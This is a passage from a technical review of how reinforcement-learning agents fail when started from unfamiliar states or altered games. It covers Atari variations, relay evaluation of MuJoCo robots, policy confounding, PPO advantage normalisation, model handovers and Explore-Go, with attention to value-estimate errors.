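PC can mislead when an agent was barely better than random in the original game, so raw scores are safer to use in such cases. In Bowling, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80 when only the top two pins were in play, but the random player's score rose from 63 to 90. PC is therefore about −3.7, a loss of 370 percent. With an earlier published random score of 23 for the original game, PC would be about −1.2.

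### Pong and Freeway

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the score is the points won minus the points lost, up to 21. The variation stops the opponent's paddle, which should make the opponent easier to beat. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road and earns a point for each crossing, and the variation stops all the cars.

| Player | Pong, original | Pong, opponent stops | Freeway, original | Freeway, cars stopped |
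|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0.4 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 |
| SCoBots | 16 | 17 | 30 | 41 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 |

PPO went from winning easily at Pong to losing heavily, a PC of −0.85. The most likely explanation is that the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. This method fails when the opponent stops moving. The original game would not expose this habit, and Delfosse and colleagues found that even maps of the screen areas that influenced the agent's choices looked sensible there.

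SCoBots' score of 17 in the easier Pong shows that a good score was possible. People's scores don't show this, because they also lost, though by slightly less than PPO. In Freeway with the cars stopped, SCoBots made 41 crossings, so PPO made at least 33 fewer than were possible.

The result for one variation may not carry over to a very similar one. When the cars stopped at the edge instead, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA, which had done so well before, scored only 11.

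Some changes meant to make a game easier may not do so. In another version of Freeway, one randomly chosen car stops, and all the agents scored between 15 and 24, whatever their design. Since such different agents scored so similarly, the game itself is probably limiting them. The chicken can only move up and down, so a car that stops in its path may block it.

### The drops by algorithm

Delfosse and colleagues also averaged the results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a human reference player. C51 and M-DQN lost 1.4, DQN 1.3, PPO 1.2 and i-DQN 1.0. IMPALA lost 0.5 and stayed above the human level on average, but it scored 0 in the simplified versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Bank Heist.

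The agents that received object information lost less. One that saw simple masks lost 0.7, two others lost 0.6 each, and SCoBots lost 0.2. SCoBots' loss of "20 percent" is a fifth of the gap between random and human scores, so an agent that started at 0.5 and lost 0.2 would have lost 40 percent of its own score.

SCoBots' score also had less room to fall, because it was 0 in the original Kangaroo and couldn't get worse in the simplified one. In Ms. Pac-Man, its score fell from 3,620 to 90 in a different maze, below the random player's 202. Its small average loss is therefore weak evidence that object information makes agents reliable, though its results in Pong and Freeway are impressive.

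Three seeds per algorithm are too few to rank the algorithms precisely. The small number matters less for the main finding, because all the pixel-based algorithms collapsed in several of the same games.

### What happened when people played

To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. Each person practised one game freely for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. They earned a bonus for high scores. After excluding people who had stopped playing or had technical problems, the researchers analysed data from 128 participants, eight or nine per game.

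Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They went from 460 to 2,431 in Kangaroo, from 2,407 to 13,223 in River Raid, and from 2,626 to 12,192 in Seaquest. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation is a different maze that is not obviously easier. The averages are imprecise because there were so few players per game, and the 95 percent intervals for the two versions are clearly separate in only six games.

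All the participants played the original game first, so some of their improvement could be due to practice. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. They averaged 460 points in the original Kangaroo, while an expert in earlier research had scored 3,035. An agent that already wins at Pong by 18 points can hardly improve. The participants could also adjust during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents had stopped learning. The comparison would have been fairer if some people had played the original twice and if each person's first attempt at the variation had been analyzed separately.

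However, none of this matters for the objection about difficulty. If practised beginners can score 2,431 in the easier Kangaroo, at least that much reward is available there, however they learned to get it. PPO scored 0. It also scored 0 in Seaquest, where people averaged 12,192, and 9 in Frostbite, where they averaged 7,540. The human scores in these games are the standard of comparison that TAR needs, and by that standard the agents failed.

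The size of a drop in score is harder to interpret, because removing enemies can also remove rewards. PPO scored 13,525 in the original Kangaroo, more than four times the expert's score. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in this game may learn to punch the monkeys on the first floor instead of climbing towards the baby kangaroo it should rescue. Without monkeys, perhaps nobody could score 13,525. The agent's low score would then partly result from pursuing the wrong goal, which its original reward had encouraged.

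### Are these shortcuts?

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, meaning cues or habits that work in the training game but have little to do with the task. The Pong results support this well, because each frame of the easier version contains the same ball and paddles in the same colours, and only the relation between them has changed.

Changing a game's colours does not affect its rules, so the best possible return stays the same. In Boxing, the pixel-based agents scored between 77 and 99 in the original game, but all of them scored below zero when the player's character was turned red. To a person this is a trivial change. PPO receives a small grey image in which a new colour appears as a new level of brightness, and nothing in its training taught it to treat the two levels alike. Agents that saw masks or similar object maps still scored between 80 and 96. This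 suggests that the pixel-based agents failed to recognise the character and that their tactics would otherwise have worked.

Object information didn't always help. All the object-based agents scored 0 in the simplified Kangaroo and in Seaquest without enemies. Several of them had also done badly in the original versions, and Seaquest without enemies is a new input even for an agent that receives only masks. We can't tell from these results whether the agents needed enemies as a cue or failed because the input was unfamiliar.

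People already know a great deal when they start a game. They recognise a car as something to avoid, and they expect an object to behave the same way after it changes colour. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) altered a game's graphics to hide the cues this knowledge depends on. Hiding some of these cues raised the time people needed to finish from 2 minutes to over 20. Knowledge about objects in general and the expectation that things look consistent were especially important.

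Agents start with none of the knowledge people bring to a game, and that knowledge is hard to acquire from a single unchanging game. The comparison with people therefore doesn't isolate a flaw in how agents learn. A person who had only seen one game, with its graphics scrambled, might also learn to follow the opponent's paddle. The cause makes little difference to reliability, though. An agent that can't cross an empty road is unreliable there whether it learned a bad habit or lacked the knowledge to form a better one.

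### Later work

The main follow-up is *JAXtari*, from the same group. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change the rules directly in the code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and again found that scores fell under most modifications, including simplifications. They acknowledge that some modifications change the difficulty or the optimal policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting results separately for visual changes, rule changes, reward changes and simplifications.

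The new software also makes a better control practical, because a PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers could therefore train a benchmark agent for each variation, as Witty and colleagues did for their five changes to Amidar, instead of relying on beginners to find out how much reward is available.

Researchers could also test agents that do start with general knowledge, such as models trained on large collections of images and text. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark on which such models played Atari games in 30-second stretches, with the game paused while they chose their moves. PPO agents still did best in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. The benchmark measures skill at the games, so it doesn't show whether general knowledge would reduce the drop when a game changes.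 The models may also have seen guides to these games in training.

None of these experiments with altered games recorded value estimates, so they provide evidence about return but not about VEE. The agents that lost at the easier Pong may have predicted either a win or a heavy defeat. Finding out would take little work, since all these agents have a network that estimates value. VEE is easiest to calculate when an agent collects no reward, as with DQN in Freeway with the cars stopped. Its true value there is zero, so its VEE is the value it predicts.

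## Starting the agent from states that other players reached

Another way to rule out a harder game is to leave the game unchanged and start the agent partway through a run by a different player, either a person or another agent. If that player went on to do well, we know a good return was available.

### Idle starts, human starts and repeated actions

Most Atari games are as predictable as Amidar, and early researchers varied the start to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) tested agents on 49 games with two kinds of start. With idle starts, the agent did nothing for a random number of frames before it took control. With human starts, it took over from one of 100 states in a professional player's games, and only the points it scored after that counted.

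Some agents scored much lower from human starts than after idle starts. In Amidar, DQN's score fell from 740 to 133, while the professional's fell only from 1,676 to 1,540, so there were still plenty of points to win from the human starts. In seven of the 49 games, DQN scored less from human starts than a player that acted at random, which never happened after idle starts. In Pong, however, its score fell only from 18.9 to 16.2.

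Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out that varying the start doesn't rule out memorising, because the game is still predictable from then on. The Brute, for example, is an algorithm that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. They recommend sticky actions instead, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action. Delfosse and colleagues later used these in their tests of simplified games. In Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns sticky actions on by default.

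Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the screen, but they usually push it only slightly off its normal route, so they don't show what it would do far from that route. Human starts can show this, which is why Witty and colleagues used them in Amidar. But any single human start may be a poor position. A late start in Pong leaves fewer than 21 points to win, and Nair's procedure doesn't check that the professional did well from that point.

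Researchers still use varied starts. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests fine-tuned agents in BabyAI, a gridworld with several rooms, by starting them at ten random positions in every room that the original agent had reached. Succeeding from a new position often requires a quite different strategy from the one that works from the usual start.

### Relay evaluation

In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh use a test called relay evaluation, in which one agent controls a simulated robot first and the tested agent then takes over. They had in mind cases such as a self-driving system that takes over from a person in the middle of a journey.

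The test uses only "controllable" states, which here means states from a high-return run that continued for at least 500 more steps. This excludes states in which the robot is already toppling and no policy could save it.

The researchers trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four MuJoCo robots and four algorithms. The robots were Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. The algorithms were SAC, PPO, TD3 (an actor-critic algorithm that uses two critics to reduce overestimation) and a variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in the robot's observations. Every agent made 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers kept each agent's 100 runs with the highest returns. They drew five states from each of these runs and started the other agents from those states. An agent failed if the simulator ended its run within 500 steps, usually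 because the robot had fallen over.

The table shows average failure rates, in percent, when both agents had trained with the same algorithm. The number before each arrow is the predecessors' failure rate, and the number after it is the tested agents' rate.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 → 38.0 | 0.6 → 60.5 | 3.9 → 81.6 | 0.1 → 77.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.8 → 26.9 | 0.3 → 36.9 | 0.0 → 70.1 | 0.6 → 76.2 |
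| Hopper | 0.4 → 32.6 | 0.5 → 19.8 | 0.9 → 56.5 | 0.0 → 39.5 |
| Ant | 0.6 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.3 → 3.8 |

On three of the four robots, agents often fell when started from states that an agent trained the same way with a different random seed had handled easily. Some agents coped far better than others (the average for SAC on Humanoid was 38.0 ± 33.9).

On Ant, failure rates were between about 2 and 10 percent for every pairing of algorithms, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. But only falls count as failures, so an Ant that stopped walking would not be counted.

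A predecessor's return from a state sets a minimum for the best possible return from that state. The predecessor kept the same robot upright for another 500 steps from the same position and speed, and because MuJoCo has no randomness, repeating its actions would produce the same result. In the Humanoid states where SAC agents fell after taking over from other SAC agents, they collected an average reward of 319 over the next 500 steps, while their predecessors collected 2,829. The tested agents therefore missed, on average, at least 2,500 of undiscounted reward that was available from those exact states. The benchmark agents in the Amidar study showed only the return available from a typical altered board of each type.

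All these states are off-policy but reachable, since other players reached them from the usual start. A failure in one of them is therefore more informative than a pass.

### How the robots fell

The researchers observed that each agent holds the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from its predecessor's posture into its own while keeping the robot balanced. When the researchers plotted states from six Humanoid agents on a two-dimensional map, the six groups hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm.

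Most falls came soon after the handover. On Humanoid, when SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, 21 percent of attempts had failed after 50 steps, 31 percent after 100, and 38 percent by the end. When the researchers let the runs continue after a fall, 33 percent still earned less than 1,500 over 500 steps, compared with a normal return of about 2,800, so an overly strict definition of falling doesn't explain the result.

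The failure rate also depends on the predecessors. SAC agents failed in 84 percent of the Humanoid states reached by the robust PPO agents, which had the highest normal returns. They failed in only 17 percent of the states reached by SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings. The researchers suggest that some of these settings produced slower robots, which are easier to take over from. A relay score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which agents reached the starting states, and two agents' scores are comparable only if they had the same predecessors.

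### What the critics predicted at the handover

Lan and colleagues also recorded the value that each SAC agent's critic gave to the state at the handover. These are the averages when the predecessors were other SAC agents. Returns cover the 500 steps after the handover.

| Robot | Estimate in own states | Estimate in foreign states, handled | Estimate in foreign states, failed | Return, handled | Return, failed |
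|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 | 2,733 | 319 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 | 2,834 | 386 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 | 1,872 | 1,032 |

On all three robots, the estimates were lower in states where the agent went on to fall, as they should be. But they were also lower in foreign states that the agent handled well. On Humanoid, the average estimate in those states was 285 lower than in the agents' own states, although the agents earned 2,733 over 500 steps, close to their usual 2,828. Even if the whole difference of 95 came in the first few steps, where discounting hardly reduces it, it would explain only a third of the drop in the estimate. The rest seems to reflect how unfamiliar the states were.

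Unfamiliarity and danger both lower the value estimate, so an agent can fail or succeed after the same estimate. In Humanoid states that TD3 agents had reached and the SAC agents failed to handle, the average estimate was 145 and the return was 388. In states that the robust PPO agents had reached and the SAC agents did handle, the average estimate was 140 and the return was 2,758.

On Hopper, the average estimates for handled and failed states differed by only 18, with spreads of 29 and 47.

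Subtracting the returns in this table from the estimates does not give VEE, because the returns are undiscounted and leave out SAC's bonus for unpredictable actions. For the Humanoid states that agents handled, subtraction gives 305 − 2,733 = −2,428. But a return of 2,733 over 500 steps is about 5.5 per step, and at γ = 0.99 a steady 5.5 per step has a discounted value of about 547. Ignoring the bonus, VEE would then be about −240, a tenth of the size.

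The same rough method suggests that these critics' estimates were too low even in many of the states where the agents fell. If an agent earns 5.5 per step and falls after collecting 319, its discounted return is about 240. The real average is somewhat lower, because some agents fell much sooner than others, but it is probably still above the critics' estimate of 103. This is the reverse of the pattern in Amidar.

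Discounting may also explain some of the puzzling result on Hopper. The agents earned about 3.7 per step, so those that failed lasted about 276 steps on average. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is about 351 for a run that ends after 276 steps, compared with 374 for one that never ends. A critic could therefore be quite accurate and still give similar values to safe states and states that lead to a fall several hundred steps later. The gap would be larger for early falls, so the critics may have failed to predict some of those. To check this, the researchers would have to discount the rewards from the same runs and add SAC's entropy bonus.

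### Restarting training from states with low estimates

The researchers also used their findings to improve training, first by starting about 90 percent of a SAC agent's training episodes in states that other trained agents (helpers) had reached. In Humanoid tests where the agent took over from SAC agents, using 16 helpers cut the failure rate from 38.0 to 13.2 percent. This takes a lot of computation, because producing one agent requires 17 training runs. With a single helper, the failure rate rose to 55.7 percent, perhaps because the agent adapted too closely to that helper.

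Their preferred method, self-trajectory augmentation, starts the agent from states it reached itself instead. During training, the algorithm archives states from which the agent collected a relatively high reward over the next 50 steps. About nine in ten training runs then start from an archived state and last 100 steps. To choose that state, the algorithm draws five candidates from the archive and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate.

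This reduced the failure rate on Humanoid from 38.0 to 5.8 percent with SAC predecessors, and from 83.8 to 25.2 percent with robust PPO predecessors, the hardest case. The agents' normal return didn't fall (5,899 compared with 5,650), and they needed no more training steps than ordinary SAC agents.

Using the value estimates to choose among archived states lowered the failure rate. With SAC predecessors, the rate was 19.7 percent when the algorithm picked a state at random, 8.5 percent when it chose between two candidates, and 5.8 percent when it chose among five. A low estimate can mean either that a state is unfamiliar or that the agent is about to fall, but the difference doesn't matter for this purpose because both are good reasons to practise there.

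Keeping old experience for longer did not help much. SAC normally learns from its latest million moves. When it learned from all three million instead, its failure rate on Humanoid was still 34.1 percent, and its failure rate on Walker2d rose from 26.9 to 41.3 percent. The agent apparently needs to act from those old states again with its current policy.

Some of the improvement may be because the agents had seen similar states before, since the archive covers a wider range of states than an ordinary agent's runs. But many of the predecessors' states were outside that range, which suggests that the agents had also learned something more general about keeping their balance.

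### Policy confounding

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes an explanation for such failures. An agent that always behaves the same way creates regularities in its own experience, and it may learn to rely on a cue that works only while it keeps behaving that way. The paper calls this *policy confounding*.

Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal only in the first cell, but its input includes past observations, so the information remains available. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step.

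At first, the agent has to use the signal all the way to the end, because it could be in any cell whichever colour the signal was. As it improves, it settles on one route for each colour. It first moves up if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows that lane to the goal. Its lane now always matches the signal's colour, so a network that ignores the signal after the first move still performs perfectly.

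Suau and colleagues define this formally. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent's network still uses, here its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward for the action when the agent has reached that location by following its policy. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter puts the agent there, whatever else is true of the state. When the agent arrives at the green goal by its own route, the reward is always 1. When an experimenter places it there, the reward may be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

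To test whether real agents develop this habit, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze so that the agent slides from one lane into the other. The agent could have changed lanes in the original maze, so the states after the ice were reachable in training too. An agent that remembers the signal can cross back, but one that relies on its location will carry on to the wrong goal.

Over ten seeds, the PPO agents' average return in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agents had settled on particular routes, while their return in the ordinary maze stayed high.

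DQN agents that learned from their last 100,000 moves performed optimally in both mazes, because their data still included detours from earlier in training. When they kept only the last 10,000 moves, they declined on the ice as well. Continuing to take a random action 10 percent of the time prevented this. PPO agents also stopped declining when the environment replaced 20 percent of their actions with random ones. But noise didn't solve the problem in Key2Door, another test environment, where the agent has to fetch a key before it opens a door.

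The researchers switched the colour of the signal in the PPO agents' input and measured how much the agents' action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it had no effect there and mattered only in the first cell. This is much better evidence for a shortcut than a low score alone, because it shows that the network had stopped using information it needed.

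The T-Maze also illustrates a failure that value estimates would not reveal. Suau and colleagues didn't measure these estimates, but suppose the critic also relies only on location. After a slide into the upper lane on a purple signal, it would predict a reward of nearly 1 just before the agent enters the green goal. The agent would get −1, so VEE would be about +2. The critic would not lower its estimate beforehand, because the agent has been in that cell in thousands of successful episodes.

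### Does this explain the falling robots?

Suau and colleagues regard the relay failures as a simple form of policy confounding. They think the robots' agents learned to rely on features of their own posture that would not be reliable under another policy. The results for the two algorithms partly fit this explanation. PPO, which learns only from its current policy's runs, failed more often than SAC on all four robots. But the PPO agents also had only a third as much training, which could account for some of the difference.

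Other evidence fits policy confounding less well. If narrow data were the main cause, learning from all three million moves should have helped SAC a good deal, as a larger memory helped DQN in the maze. It helped only slightly on Humanoid and made SAC worse on Walker2d. The critics' estimates also dropped sharply in many foreign states, which we would not expect in the maze. The drop suggests that the networks were responding to postures they had rarely or never seen. An agent can fall in such a state because it never practised there, even if it has learned no shortcut. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent of the signal test on these robots, so policy confounding is still only a possible explanation for their falls.

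Agents show some sign of similar habits in more realistic tasks. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that drone-racing agents trained on a single track appear to find one rewarding sequence of moves and repeat it, instead of learning to fly through gates in general. An agent trained to generalise was only about 15 percent slower than the single-track agents.

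### The advantage function and a detail of PPO

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that PPO's use of advantages (outcomes measured against the critic's predictions) should weaken policy confounding, but that a common implementation detail cancels the benefit.

He uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent starts in a corridor with the key at one end and the door at the other. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 1, and reaching it without the key gives nothing. The agent can see whether it has the key, but if it always fetches the key first, it can ignore that information and move right whenever it is near the door.

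Suppose the critic sees only location. Even under a random policy, the agent has the key 83 percent of the time when it is next to the door, and the average value there is 0.695. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. Training on these raw values would reinforce moving right with the key but would not discourage it without the key. The advantages are 1 − 0.695 = 0.305 with the key and 0 − 0.695 = −0.695 without it, so the rare case without the key produces the larger update, which discourages the habit of moving right.

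This becomes more pronounced as the policy improves. When the agent picks the best action 90 percent of the time, the advantage of moving right is 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. Suau proves that this holds generally:

$$A(s,a) = \left(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\right)\left(q_\pi(s,a) - \tilde q\right)$$

Here P is the probability of this state and action among all those that look the same to the critic, and $\tilde q$ is the average value of the others. The advantage shrinks as a case becomes more common, so familiar successes influence training less and less.

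As the policy improves, the critic's prediction next to the door rises from 0.695 to 0.994, whether or not the agent has the key. If an experimenter started an agent there without the key and it moved right, the prediction would be too high by its full value. VEE in this unfamiliar state would therefore get worse as training performance improved.

In experiments with ten seeds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in altered versions of Key2Door, the T-Maze and a third small maze, while agents trained on raw values did badly. The PPO agents in *Bad Habits* also used advantages, but they failed. Suau attributes their failure to normalisation. Most PPO software rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If a batch contains only familiar successes, with a mean advantage of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, an advantage of 0.006 becomes 0.6, so common cases regain their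 influence. When he turned normalisation on in Key2Door, the agents failed in the altered version.

Reweighting may not be the only reason advantages helped. In the T-Maze, agents trained on raw values settled on one fixed path for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using varied paths, and this variety would also have kept the signal useful. Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks because he tested only three small gridworlds, which he and his colleagues designed to expose the problem.

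### Handovers between language models

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) applied the relay design to language models by having one model start fixing a software bug and another finish. The study used 500 real programming problems and two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one.

When the stronger model took over with the full record of the weaker one's work, it made up less than half of the quality gap between them. The weaker Claude model solved 60.7 percent of the problems alone and the stronger one 79.2 percent, but the stronger one solved only 69.2 percent after a handover. The stronger model could in principle have done better by undoing the earlier edits and starting again, much as an agent could do better in a controllable state.

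Ganz and colleagues then removed the record but kept the edited files. The success rate of the stronger Claude model, which had taken over from a weaker one, rose to 72.4 percent. The stronger GPT model's rate in the same position rose from 67.5 to 79.7 percent, close to the 83.7 percent it achieved alone. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the text the stronger models inherited and not from the state of the software. A weaker Claude model that took over from a stronger one did worse without the record, solving 60.9 percent of the problems instead of 65.6 percent.

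Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, used a more controlled disturbance. They gave 15 open-weight models mathematics problems that all of them could reliably solve, interrupted each model's reasoning with a passage about a different problem, and let it continue. On average, the models still reached the right answer in 74.9 percent of cases. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary score in mathematics (82.6 percent) but recovered in only 33.4 percent of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 percent and recovered in 98.4 percent. As with the robots, a good score on a model's own runs was a poor guide to how it would continue from a state it had not reached itself.

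## Exact value errors in small worlds

In the experiments so far, researchers sampled some unfamiliar states and estimated the return available there from rollouts, another player's return or a benchmark agent. In a small enough gridworld, a researcher can instead list every state the agent could reach in training and compute each state's optimal value exactly. Comparing these values with the agent's estimates gives the error in every listed state, without sampling noise.

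Four Rooms, the gridworld with movable doorways, is small enough to compute state values exactly. Walls divide the grid into four rooms connected by single-cell doorways. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal. Since nothing is random, the optimal value of a state depends only on the length of the shortest route to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a state is worth 1 if it is one step from the goal, 0.99 if it is two steps away, and 0.83 if it is 20 steps away.

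The agent's actions can't move the doorways or the goal, so the reachable states are all the positions and directions the agent could have in its training layouts. Every state in a layout with new doorways is unreachable.

### Wider practice helps in new layouts

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) trained DQNs from 40 starting states in a version of Four Rooms with three-by-three-cell rooms. A layout has 40 free cells and the agent can face four ways, so there are about 160 states per layout and at most about 6,400 in all.

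The agents began by acting at random and gradually explored less. The researchers varied how long this took, from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. They kept every move in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns.

The researchers then checked which action had the highest estimated value in every reachable state. Agents that had explored for longer chose an optimal action in a larger share of these states, although their return in training was about the same. These agents also did better in two tests. The first placed them in new positions in the training layouts that they could have reached during training. The second used the same positions and goals but moved the doorways, so none of its states could have been reached during training. Each setting was run with 100 seeds, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation.

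Test performance also depended on how the agents sampled their experience. When they sampled every recorded state-action pair equally often, performance kept improving for a million steps. With ordinary sampling, it began to decline after 500,000 steps, when exploration had ended and routine moves made up a growing share of the data.

Agents that explored for longer did better in reachable states because they had learned the right action in more of them. That practice can't directly explain their gain in layouts with new doorways. To find the source of that gain, the researchers froze the early layers of the trained networks, up to and including the first fully connected layer. They then reset the later layers and retrained them on a narrow set of moves from near-optimal runs. The agents quickly recovered their earlier performance, and those whose frozen layers came from longer exploration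 still generalised better. Wider experience had therefore improved the features the early layers extract.

Freezing only the convolutional layers did not preserve the benefit. This may help explain why Witty and colleagues, who froze only those layers in Amidar, found no consistent advantage for agents that had coped well with altered boards. However, they had also changed the game's rules.

### The cross-shaped board

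Weltevrede and colleagues use a smaller example to explain how practice in reachable states can improve an agent's behaviour in unreachable ones. An agent must reach a green square in the middle of a cross-shaped board. It trains on four boards, each with a different background colour and a starting point at the end of a different arm.

Suppose the board is blue when the agent starts at the top, and the best move from there is down at every step until it reaches the goal. Once the agent has settled on the best routes, it sees a blue board only when it should go down. It can then choose its actions by colour and ignore its position, which won't work on a white board.

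The agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next, so it could visit all four arms on every board. If it trains in all these states, it will see blue backgrounds with each of the four best actions and the top arm in four colours. Colour then no longer indicates the best action, but position still does. The extra states work like data augmentation in image recognition, where researchers add altered copies of each training picture so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. Policy confounding has a similar cause, since an agent's usual behaviour makes a misleading cue look reliable.

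Over 100 seeds, ordinary PPO agents learned all four boards but often failed on a white board. Agents that also trained from other positions learned more slowly but did much better on the white board.

### Random moves can make value estimates worse

The simplest way to widen an agent's experience is to add random moves to its training data. Weltevrede and colleagues tried this in their later Four Rooms study, with 200 training layouts, 200 unreachable test layouts and 20 seeds. They compared the DQN's highest estimate in each reachable state with that state's optimal value, then averaged the errors. Adding a small share of random moves left training performance almost unchanged and slightly improved performance in the test layouts, but raised the value error.

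One-step updates explain the higher error. Suppose a random move takes the agent into a corner with an optimal value of 0.80. To update its estimate for that move, the algorithm uses the value of the best action in the corner. If the agent has never tried that action there, the network's estimate is an extrapolation. An extrapolated value of 1 gives the move a target of 0.99, when the correct target is about 0.79. The agent could correct the mistake by following its own policy from the corner to the goal, but an exploring agent usually goes in another direction.

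Wrong targets could also harm performance in new layouts, because a network can fit a wrong target only by memorising something particular to that state, such as a combination of colour and position, which doesn't help in other layouts. But even a wrong target can break the link between colour and action on the cross-shaped board. Weltevrede and colleagues think the benefit of the random moves slightly outweighed the harm in Four Rooms.

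### Explore-Go

Their own method, Explore-Go, is designed to widen the agent's experience without adding bad targets. It changes how each training episode begins.

1. Draw a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K. In Four Rooms, K was 50 and an episode could last 100 steps.
2. For k steps, follow an exploration policy that ignores the task's reward and seeks out rare moves.
3. Leave these k steps out of the agent's training data.
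4. Treat the current state as the start of the episode. The agent now acts as usual and trains on everything that follows.

The exploration policy receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an action it has taken N times in a given state across all of training, but only the first time it takes that action there in each episode. An action with a count of 100 therefore earns a bonus of 0.1 at most once per episode.

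From its new starting state, the agent follows its own policy towards the goal, so it tries the actions its one-step targets depend on. The method changes only the starting states, so it also works with PPO, which has to learn from its current policy's runs. The random starting actions that helped most in Amidar are a simpler version of the same idea.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with three other ways of training a DQN. All four had the same number of steps in the environment, including those that Explore-Go discards. The first was an ordinary DQN with a small exploration bonus, and the second had a bonus 50 times as large. The third, temporally equalised exploration (TEE), collected data with 50 copies of the agent that had different bonuses, so that some kept exploring throughout training.

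TEE tried a larger share of the possible moves than Explore-Go but did worse in the test layouts. Its value error was much higher than Explore-Go's and fell only slowly towards the ordinary DQN's level. The larger bonus also widened the agent's coverage and made its replay buffer more varied, but it did not make the estimates more accurate. Explore-Go had wide coverage, the lowest error and the best test performance.

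The researchers also put the discarded steps back into the training data. The value error rose and test performance fell, even though the agents explored as before. This is the study's best evidence that accurate targets matter as well as varied states. It isn't conclusive, because the exploratory steps also took up space in the replay buffer, which left the agents with less practice at reaching the goal.

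Explore-Go improved PPO's performance in new Four Rooms layouts too, although PPO did worse in training. It also helped in a first-person maze based on the game Doom, where agents trained with four goal positions and were tested with 14. In two simulated robot tasks, the gain was small and possibly due to chance when agents received the robot's exact state, but it was clear in one task when they received images. The researchers could not list every state in these larger environments, so they could not compare exact value errors.

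### Why this error is not VEE

The error in the Four Rooms study is $\hat v(s) - v^*(s)$. Unlike VEE, it leaves out the agent's shortfall from the optimum.

Suppose an agent in a test layout walks back and forth in front of a wall that had a doorway in training. The goal is 11 steps away, so the optimal value is about 0.90, and the network predicts 0.90. The error against the optimum is zero, but the agent will never collect the reward, so VEE is +0.90.

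Weltevrede and colleagues also averaged the error over the training layouts only, so their figures don't measure the estimates' accuracy in the test layouts. Because they used only the highest estimate in each state, an agent could have an error of zero while giving that estimate to the wrong action.

The paper says its results "do not fully isolate or prove" a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Explore-Go changes the range of states, the accuracy of the targets and the amount of training data at once. A cleaner experiment could train several networks on the same states, some with the correct optimal values as targets and others with errors of a known size added to those values. This is feasible in Four Rooms because the correct values can be computed.

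Four Rooms is deterministic, so one rollout of a greedy agent from each state would also be enough to measure VEE in the test layouts. With the optimal value as well, a researcher could work out how much of VEE comes from misjudging the best available return and how much from bad behaviour. The Amidar experiments could not separate these two sources in unreachable states.

### Biased estimates and better scores in Procgen

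Results from Procgen, the suite of games with computer-generated levels, complicate the case for accurate value estimates. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song (2022) improved agents' scores in new levels with methods that made the agents' value estimates too low for part or all of training.

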